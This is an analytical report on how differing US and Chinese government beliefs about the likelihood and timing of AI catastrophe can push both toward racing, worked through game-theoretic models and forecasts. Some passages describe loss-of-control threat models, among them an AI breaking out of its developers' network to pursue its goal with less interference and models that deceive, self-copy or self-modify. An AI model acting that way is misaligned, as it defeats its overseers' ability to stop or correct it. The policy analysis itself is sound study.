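# How rival governments' different beliefs about when AI becomes catastrophic can push both to race

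## Background: the AI race and the two dangers governments weigh

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Senior officials in both countries have said publicly that the technology could do harm on a very large scale, and both governments are trying to develop it faster.

Leaders who warn about AI's dangers often also call for speed. In his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), China's president, Xi Jinping, asked for constant work to "forestall loss of control" and also told countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". ABC7 Chicago's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that in September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away" and wanted just as much to keep the American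 edge over China. President Donald Trump is a partial exception. He argues for speed because "whoever wins AI wins", and although he accepts that some rules may be necessary, he blames the louder warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, 2026, and for the first time jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither announced a slowdown. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", and Xi told them AI was an engine of growth, IANS reported in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

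Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, gave the usual explanation for the race in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), saying that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. This explanation is incomplete, because a catastrophe of the size the warnings describe would wipe out whatever the winner had gained. Competition explains the hurry only if officials think the catastrophe is unlikely or far off, or if they expect their rival to run the risk regardless of what they do.

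### Who races, and towards what

To race, or accelerate, is to speed up the development of advanced AI at the expense of precautions, in order to get there before a rival. Restraint means developing it more slowly and with more precautions, or pausing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave an example of racing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of essays from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). AI companies had sometimes held a model back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage attributed the change partly to more practiced safety teams and partly to competition.

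Companies do most of the work of building AI. Private investment drives that work in the United States, while state planning steers it in China, according to Brookings's *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, cited estimates that American spending on data centers and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Governments subsidize companies, help them guard their secrets, speed up permits for data centers, and decide what to forbid. They also obstruct each other. US export controls keep certain advanced chips from Chinese developers, which Chan says slows those developers now and gives Chinese officials a stronger reason to build their own chip supply chain.

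A company and its government can want different things. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also cut back, while Trump was arguing against slowing down. Despite announcing the slowdown, Amodei warned that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reported.

The United States and China are the main case because they have most of what an AI race requires. In 2022, 28% of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26% from China, according to figures cited in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). The American lead is also small enough to lose. R. David Edelman, a former adviser to President Obama, told Brookings that estimates of it ranged from three to eighteen months.

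The leaders in this contest hope to reach what is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, while superintelligence is far more capable than people in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either, and Edelman thought one could argue that some form of AGI already existed. The White House has made the term "superintelligence" harder to use, since Trump applies "super intelligence" to all AI.

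Chan and Edelman both think that the word "race" oversimplifies the competition. Chan said that American developers want AGI, whereas Chinese leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and want to use it in factories, hospitals and government offices. If Chan is right, American officials may be racing to AGI because they mistakenly believe that China's leaders are too. Edelman suspected that American politicians also use the race partly to justify policies they favor anyway.

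### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by people with an AI that does what they want, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The fear is that a small group could soon do what once took a state program. Brundage argued that a model merely "good enough" to design a new pathogen or carry out a crippling cyberattack would spread faster than safeguards against it. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, ranked this spread of destructive power above conflict between great powers as a threat from AGI. By 2025, leading AI companies were reporting that their systems had begun to make sophisticated attacks easier. Such attacks become easier still as models improve, so a government can compare incidents from year to year and adjust its response gradually. One engineered epidemic could break that gradual pattern, though states have agencies and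 plans for epidemics.

Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against their developers' wishes and can no longer be stopped or corrected. It can happen without a malicious user. Brundage wrote that developers find it increasingly easy to build a system that can work out what people want, but much harder to ensure that those wishes govern its behavior. A system trained to pursue almost any large goal, even advancing mathematics, might break out of its developers' network so that it could pursue the goal with less interference. Brundage also observed that the best argument for the safety of current systems was that they were not capable enough to do much damage. That argument fails once systems become capable enough, which is why loss of control may come suddenly. No full-scale case has ever occurred, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequency.

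The probabilities people cite are therefore judgments. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News. Don Beyer, a US congressman, argued in 2024 that even one chance in a thousand would be too much to ignore. Beyer was making a point rather than a forecast, but the two figures differ by a factor of 100, and officials have no record of earlier cases from which to judge which is closer to the truth.

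In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, contrasted AI with older dangers. Nuclear weapons have a blast yield and a fallout pattern, and climate change has measurable indicators, but people cannot agree whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines. Dong concluded that states and companies promote whichever definition suits them. In Dong's example, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American firms essential partners in any solution. Self-interest does not fully explain why people give warnings, because Chinese scientists with no stake in American firms have given the same ones. But it does explain why an official might hear a rival's warning as a move in the competition.

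### Likelihood, date and the rival's view

A government's belief about the risk is its own estimate of how likely, how bad and how near a catastrophe is. Timing should be considered separately because two governments can agree on how likely a catastrophe is but not on when it would happen. Suppose both put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 10%, but one thinks it would come around 2028 and the other around 2045. For the first government, racing now means racing into the dangerous period, while the second may think it has time to win and make the technology safe afterwards.

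Experts' timelines, meaning their beliefs about when a capability or danger will arrive, differ widely. In the RAND volume, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps, in the same volume, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away.

A government also has a separate belief about how great its rival thinks the risk is. This belief can be wrong even when the government has judged the danger itself correctly. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had called for talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They may have been right about the motive. Either way, a government that interprets its rival's talk of danger as fear of losing has little reason to expect the rival to hold back.

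In 2024, Wasil and Durgin compared public statements by Chinese and American experts to see how far their views differed. They searched in Chinese for terms such as AGI, existential risk and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), and followed a similar procedure for the United States. They prioritized officials, senior academics, people at leading AI companies and likely government advisers.

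Experts in China and the United States worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". A Chinese standards committee told providers to be wary of any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Four American senators warned of AI-assisted biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Senate committee that loss of control could emerge within a few years. The Chinese standards also listed content that "violates core Socialist values" among the main security risks, reflecting a concern about the state's control of speech that did not appear in the American statements.

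This is good evidence that the fear exists in both countries, but weak evidence of anything more. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, which they could have found even if only a handful of professors were worried. They did not try to measure how common the view was or how plausible each side found it, and they had no access to what policymakers say in private.

Governments may also use similar words for different fears. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's speech in Shanghai contained his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She said it was unclear whether China's leaders shared the concerns of the international AI safety community. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

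### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two small games show how such beliefs affect a decision. In each game, governments A and B choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's; higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

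| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Kreps saw this structure in openness about AI, where a state that reveals its work while its rival hides its own may end up at a disadvantage.

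In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it does not. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare instead.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
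| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs differ from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the 3s and 4s have swapped places. Each government now prefers joint restraint to racing alone, because it thinks the catastrophe it would risk by racing outweighs the lead it would gain. Its best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to hold back. If we treat the numbers as actual values and let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better only when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2p for holding back and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

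A government's belief about the risk thus helps determine which game it is in, and in the assurance game, its belief about the rival's belief helps determine how it plays. Formal race models add a case in which a government is so afraid that it holds back even while its rival races. If both governments think a lead is worth more than the danger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and correcting their views of each other would not stop them from racing. But a government that expects catastrophe soon may face an assurance game while its rival, which expects it late or not at all, faces a prisoner's dilemma. The rival then races, and the fearful government races because it expects the rival to. Two fearful governments can also end up racing if each underestimates the other's fear.

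The argument is that the two governments expect catastrophe at different dates and in different forms, so they disagree about how harmful racing would be. Neither can be sure what the other expects, so each doubts that the other will hold back. Both therefore race, even if one or both would prefer that neither did.

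## When fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to stop a race

Suppose two governments agree about the danger, and each knows the other agrees. This is unrealistic, but it shows how much they can fear a catastrophe and still race without any misunderstanding between them.

### The gain from racing alone

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a small model of this case. Two countries choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some precautions. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and that country receives A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country develops it with probability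 x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe, whether from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

Suppose the rival holds back. A government that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it races instead, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and the part before c is the gain from racing alone:

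G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Here A − B is the gap between first and second place, and 0.5 − x is how much acceleration improves a government's chance of coming first. If G exceeds c, a government gains by racing even if its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds G, it is an assurance game.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Acceleration then raises a government's chance of first place from 50% to 70%, and G is 0.2 × 80 = 16. One government's expected results are:

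| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 60 | 44 − c |
| **Races** | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, a government that races alone gets 66, compared with 60 if neither races. Both governments therefore race, and each ends up with 50. If c is 25, racing alone brings only 51, so two governments that trust each other can both hold back and get 60 each.

The gap between first and second place is 80 in this example, yet an expected loss of just over 16 is enough to change the game. A 10% chance of losing 160 would put a government at the boundary. The threshold is low because accelerating improves the odds of winning by only 20 percentage points. If accelerating practically guaranteed first place, G would be close to 40, and if it barely helped, almost any fear would be enough. Officials who argue for racing because the winner takes everything therefore also have to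 show that cutting precautions makes winning much more likely.

Fear has no effect when the rival races (the right-hand column). A government then gets 60 − c by racing and 44 − c by holding back, so racing is better by 16 however large c is. A big enough c makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable too. This follows from the assumption that one country's acceleration brings on the whole of c. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more danger than one. With these numbers, a government would hold back even against a racing rival if its own acceleration added more than 16 to the expected loss.

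Governments also have options other than racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation produced the highest economic growth, but both sides chose sabotage when the game was played only once.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The quantity G compares fast development with slow development. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, compares building superintelligence with not building it, which gives a simpler rule. If nobody builds it, nothing changes, and both sides get 0. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not. Let q be the chance that it loses control. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

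q > W/(W + D)

If a government thinks doom is as bad as winning is good, it prefers mutual restraint to building alone only when the chance of doom exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Congressman Don Beyer's figure of one in a thousand would be enough only for a government that thought doom more than 999 times as bad.

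The post replied to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a country that builds superintelligence in secret and keeps control of it wins. Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is roughly as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, since a government that trusts its rival not to build has no reason to fear losing. One reader objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, particularly to a leader who hopes that superintelligence would cure aging. That would bring the threshold back to 50% or higher.

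Ash's worry about secrecy is harder to answer. The rule shows when two governments could both be content not to build, but neither can use it to check whether the other is building. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher also quoted in the post, thought any treaty would be unstable because of the incentive to break out of it and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". A high enough q removes the incentive, but each government may still fear that the other is building.

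### How much trust restraint requires

The example with G = 16 can show how much trust is enough. With p again standing for the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

p > G/c

If c is 20, a government has to be more than 80% sure of its rival. That threshold falls to 64% if c is 25 and to 10% if c is 160. The more frightened a government is, the less trust it needs, though it always needs some.

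In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued for cooperation on the grounds that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they called a "trust dilemma". They accepted two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argued that a stronger case for racing also implies a more dangerous race, for three reasons. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before it was finished. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. The few people in charge of the system could also use it to overpower their own country's institutions.

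In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is better for a side if the chance that the other will also hold back is more than one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement.

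That conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous they assume racing to be. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States also considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about survival would build, since 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it was more than 90% sure that China would too. A country that races alone destroys four fifths of the value of mutual restraint in the first example, but a tenth in this one. Advocates and opponents of racing could therefore agree that the situation is an assurance game and still disagree about whether to race.

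In *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips that could prove how they had been used, Aarne and Petrie (2025) considered when governments might secretly break an existing agreement. They valued the agreement at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only for a government with more than a 74% chance of winning the race it starts. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Fast detection would keep a cheating government's chance of winning near 50%. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that cheating is therefore somewhat more tempting than their formula implies.

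Inspections also cost money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a newer model and finds that an agreement is possible when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome in this model too.

### Pausing while the rival races

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how far competing teams would cut precautions. Their model strongly influenced later ones. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

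Suppose two teams are as hostile as the model allows, and skill varies over the same range as safety. If neither knows how skilled anyone is, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they learn their own skill, or everyone's, the chance rises to 67%. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leading team cuts them when it sees a rival close behind. Hostility matters even more than what the teams know. If they were half as hostile, two uninformed teams would take full precautions.

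But the model by Armstrong and colleagues limits how bad a disaster can seem. Its bitterest enemies consider a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster, and nobody considers a disaster any worse than that. People who warn that superintelligence could cause extinction usually believe that extinction would be far worse than losing to a foreign government.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed the upper limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. The group is based mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two of its seven members also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, total defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is a loss of K, which can be any size. (The paper's symbol is C, but this report uses K to avoid confusion with c.) If a state races and comes first,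 its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses removes that risk but becomes slower, though it may still win. An uncertainty parameter sets how reliably the faster side comes first.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the uncertainty parameter at 0.1, the formulas give one state these chances:

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Safe win | Catastrophe |
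|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

If its rival has paused, a state that races raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. Once K exceeds 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6, the added risk outweighs the added chance of winning, so the state will match its rival's pause.

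Pausing is much less attractive if the rival keeps racing. It lowers a state's chance of a safe victory by about 24 percentage points but lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 3, because the rival will probably build the dangerous system anyway. Using the unrounded figures, pausing is worthwhile only if K is at least about 8.9. A state with K = 5, which considers a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good, would join a pause but would not start one unless it expected the other side to follow.

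Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. Three can occur between equally matched states. In Preemption, where K is below 1.6, both race. In Trust, where K is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, where K is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only when one state is well ahead. For example, if the leader would win 88% of contests in which both chose the same strategy, Subversion occurs when K is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races because cutting precautions gives it a much better chance of winning. A long lead can therefore let the leader give up little by pausing, without making the laggard any more willing to stop.

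The thresholds fall when the loser loses less. If a safe defeat keeps 30% of the value of a win, a state will match a rival's pause once K reaches 0.8 and pause alone once it reaches 5.9. The thresholds also fall when the contest is less predictable. If the winner takes everything and the uncertainty parameter is doubled to 0.2, they are 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it makes speed less decisive, so a state gains less by cutting precautions.

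Nobody has measured K for any government. The paper argues that K is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of worry, but they do not show whether a government's K is nearer 1 or 9.

### When a worse catastrophe makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker result. Tan models the end of the race, when each of two rivals must either deploy AGI or let the other deploy it. The one that deploys pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the deployer wins a prize V. Otherwise both rivals suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything:

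- deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- coming second is worth −(1 − π)D.

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, whether D is a recession or extinction. But the deployer expects a net gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A government in that range expects to lose by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second.

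For example, suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. A government deploys once the prize is above 12.5, but deployment has positive value only above 37.5. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so the suicide region becomes twice as wide.

In the model, a larger D makes more of the racing that would have happened anyway self-destructive, but it does not cause any additional racing. The cancellation applies more to the size of the catastrophe than to its probability. If π drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the prize has to reach 20 instead of 12.5 before anyone deploys, because deploying an unsafe system wins nothing.

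The result follows from Tan's assumption that a government that waits gets its rival's AGI instead, with the same chance of disaster. Waiting therefore gives up the prize without reducing the risk. Tan justifies this assumption by saying that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is a given. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, the cost c cancels for the same reason whenever the rival races. The two models differ mainly in whether the rival might hold back.

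If waiting instead meant that nobody deployed, coming second would be worth 0, and a government would deploy only if it expected to gain from deploying. If we ignore the investment cost, the condition for this is again the W/(W + D) rule. Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike can preserve the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike.

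Tan also describes ways to change this result. With reliable monitoring, the leader could see that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, and could then wait. But near the finish, a laggard might see from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system first. Sharing the prize works more directly because it makes coming second less bad. In the example with D at 100, giving the second country 40% would delay deployment until the two countries together could expect to gain from it. A penalty that fell only on the deployer would not cancel out either, but Tan calculates that it would have to be 2D, and admits that nobody could post a bond that large against the end of the world.

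Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race if a government thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. It then sees more danger in letting the rival deploy first, and its reason to deploy first grows with D, the harm from a catastrophe. If D is 100 and the government thinks its precautions make catastrophe 10 percentage points less likely, going first reduces the expected harm by 10. That is enough to cover the whole investment cost in the example, so the government would deploy even for almost no prize.

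Tan's argument is most convincing for the last weeks before deployment, when a rival may be about to act and there is little time to improve safety. It is weaker for the years before that. In Tan's equations, more time spent on safety research raises π, but Tan compares going first with coming second using the same π for both. If holding back would persuade a rival to slow down, or would lead to a safer system, the expected loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison.

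### The assumption of a shared estimate

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the same benefits and risks, even in the version of their model where the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. They leave "differing perceptions" and incomplete information for future work. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity that both states face, and also leave unequal beliefs for later. They conjecture that such beliefs, and how easily each state can find out what the other believes, would affect whether a moratorium is rational.

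## How the expected date of catastrophe changes the choice

A government can switch from restraint to racing just because it changes its estimate of when AGI or the catastrophe will arrive, even if the size of the catastrophe and the gain from racing alone (G) stay the same. A harm that comes long after the prize counts for less today, and a long wait for AGI gives more weight to whatever a country earns before then.

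### Harm that comes later than the prize

Governments usually treat a future loss as smaller than the same loss now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, they divide a loss n years away by 1.05ⁿ.

When G is again 16 and the expected loss from catastrophe, c, is 30, two governments that expect the catastrophe at the same time as the prize can both hold back if they trust each other, because c exceeds G. A government that expects the catastrophe twenty years after the prize, and discounts at 5% a year, values the loss at 30/1.05²⁰, or about 11. That is less than G, so this government is in a prisoner's dilemma and races, even though it expects the same catastrophe with the same probability.

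A shorter gap leaves the assurance game in place but makes it more fragile, because the trust that restraint requires is G/c, and c has shrunk:

| Years from prize to catastrophe | What a loss of 30 counts as | How sure a government must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 53% |
| 5 | 23.5 | 68% |
| 10 | 18.4 | 87% |
| 20 | 11.3 | No level of trust is enough |

At an annual discount rate of 5%, the choice becomes a prisoner's dilemma if catastrophe is expected more than about 13 years away. The threshold is 32 years at 2% and 7 years at 10%. A leader who cares mainly about what happens before the next election is effectively using a very high discount rate.

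This effect depends on the harm coming later than the prize. If both are twenty years away, discounting reduces the gain G from 16 to 6 and the loss c from 30 to 11, so the loss is still larger. Believing that AGI is twenty years away is therefore not a reason to race on these grounds. Abraham and colleagues' model has no such delay, because the catastrophe happens when AGI arrives and the prize is already a discounted value. An official who wants to discount c further needs a reason to think the harm will come after the benefits.

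The prize might come before the harm. The winner could enjoy years of growth and military advantage before it lost control of its systems, or before the know-how reached a group that wanted a weapon. But the harm could also come first. An AI might escape from its developer before it had earned anyone much, and the economic benefits might take a decade to spread. If the prize came ten years after the harm, a G of 16 would count as 9.8 after discounting, and even an expected loss of 10 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

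### Near and distant AGI in the repeated game

Timing has a second effect when the two countries choose repeatedly. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p. (In the previous section p stood for trust in the rival; here it measures only how distant AGI is.) If AGI arrives, the payoffs are the same as before. If it does not, each country collects an interim return on its progress so far, which is C if both hold back and F if it races alone.

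In the simplest version, each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable if

((1 − p)/p)(G − c) < C − F

The right-hand side is how much more a country gains per round from restraint than from racing alone. The left-hand side is the gain from racing alone on the day AGI arrives, divided by the expected number of rounds before that day. That number is p/(1 − p), which is one if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9.

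Suppose c is 30 and racing alone earns 5 more per round than restraint. If p is 0.5, the left side is −14 and the right side is −5, so restraint holds. A government that raced could expect one round of the extra 5, followed by a net loss of 14. If p is 0.9, the left side rises to about −1.6, which is above −5, so restraint fails. The government could then expect nine rounds of extra returns, and their total of 45 exceeds the loss of 14.

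Now suppose c is 10 and restraint earns 5 more per round. If p is 0.5, the comparison is 6 against 5, so restraint fails. Raising p to 0.9 makes the comparison 0.7 against 5, so restraint holds and the effect of distance is reversed.

The table gives the total expected gain from racing while the rival holds back. Restraint holds where this gain is negative. The model doesn't specify the length of a round, but if a round is a year, the waits are in years.

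| Average wait for AGI | c = 30, racing earns 5 more per round | c = 10, restraint earns 5 more per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds (p = 0.5) | −9 | +1 |
| 3 rounds (p = 0.67) | −4 | −4 |
| 5 rounds (p = 0.8) | +6 | −14 |
| 10 rounds (p = 0.9) | +31 | −39 |

Abraham and colleagues list a high p, and therefore a long expected wait, among the conditions that make cooperation easier, because interim returns then matter more. This holds only if those returns favor restraint. If they favor racing, a long wait makes cooperation harder. The date makes no difference when a government's interim returns and its view of the final outcome favor the same choice. A government that fears catastrophe more than it values G, and also earns more in the interim by holding back, will hold back whatever the date, and one in the opposite position will always race.

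The report gives no figures for C and F, and it is hard to say which is larger. The best model attracts customers and investors, so racing probably brings greater benefits in most years. But Abraham and colleagues mention that fast development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress.

The calculation also assumes that the rival keeps holding back while the other country pulls ahead. Abraham and colleagues drop this assumption in another version, where both countries hold back until one accelerates and then both race permanently, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Restraint failed earlier with c = 30 and p = 0.9, but it holds here with the same values if mutual racing earns no more per round than mutual restraint. A government that accelerates first has a 10% chance of gaining 16 at once and a 90% chance of gaining one extra 5, for an average gain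 of 6.1, but it sets off a race in which it loses 30.

But this kind of threat works only if there will probably be a later round in which to retaliate, and the rival must also be able to detect the breach. With c = 10 and restraint earning 5 more per round than racing alone, the threat stops working once the chance of AGI arriving in any one round passes about 71%. Root found that repetition strengthened the incentives to compete, but that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model included catastrophic risks that accumulate over time.

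### "Too far off" and "too close"

People who argue against slowing down often say that the danger is too far off to justify it. This is the position of the government with c = 30 and ten years to wait. It may fear AGI greatly, but it would lose nine years of extra returns by holding back. A government that expects the harm to come decades after the prize can make the same argument because it discounts future harm.

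Others say that AGI is too close to slow down now. The government with c = 10 and two years to wait is in this situation, because it could win the prize soon and restraint has little time left to bring benefits. As an example from industry, Abraham and colleagues cite Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, who pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks and described this as necessary to win the AGI race. Tan's model of the final weeks provides a different justification, which is that waiting does not remove the danger if the rival is about to deploy anyway.

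An official cannot go from the first argument to the second just because time has passed. If the reason for not slowing down was that AGI was far off and racing brought large benefits in the meantime, then AGI getting closer is a reason to slow down. To conclude instead that AGI is now too close to slow down, the official must also have decided that the catastrophe is less serious than G, or that the rival will not hold back. Either may be true, but the official would need to argue for it separately.

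### Forecasts of arrival in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast for AGI twice in 2026. He uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

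Hassabis's revisions are large enough to change a government's choice in the table. A government with c = 30 would race if it expected a five-year wait and hold back if it expected three. One with c = 10 would hold back at three years and race at two. The numbers are invented, but they show how changing a forecast by a couple of years can lead two governments to change their choices in opposite directions.

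Many serious people expect a much longer wait. Kreps, for example, expects 15 to 30 years from 2025. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, sorts the debate into three camps. One expects autonomous systems with superhuman abilities, possibly within years. Another compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to spread over decades, as institutions reorganize around it. The third thinks current systems are overhyped and will stay limited. The report attributes much of the disagreement to the comparisons people start from, and to whether they look at test scores or at how AI performs in real workplaces. More test results alone are therefore unlikely to settle it.

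The best recent evidence for short timelines comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that, on its main measure, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

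The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. If a government thought AGI was ten years away at the old pace, a steady speed-up of 1.1 would cut that to about nine years, and one of 2.9 would cut it to about three and a half. With c = 30, the government would race at nine years and hold back at three and a half. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

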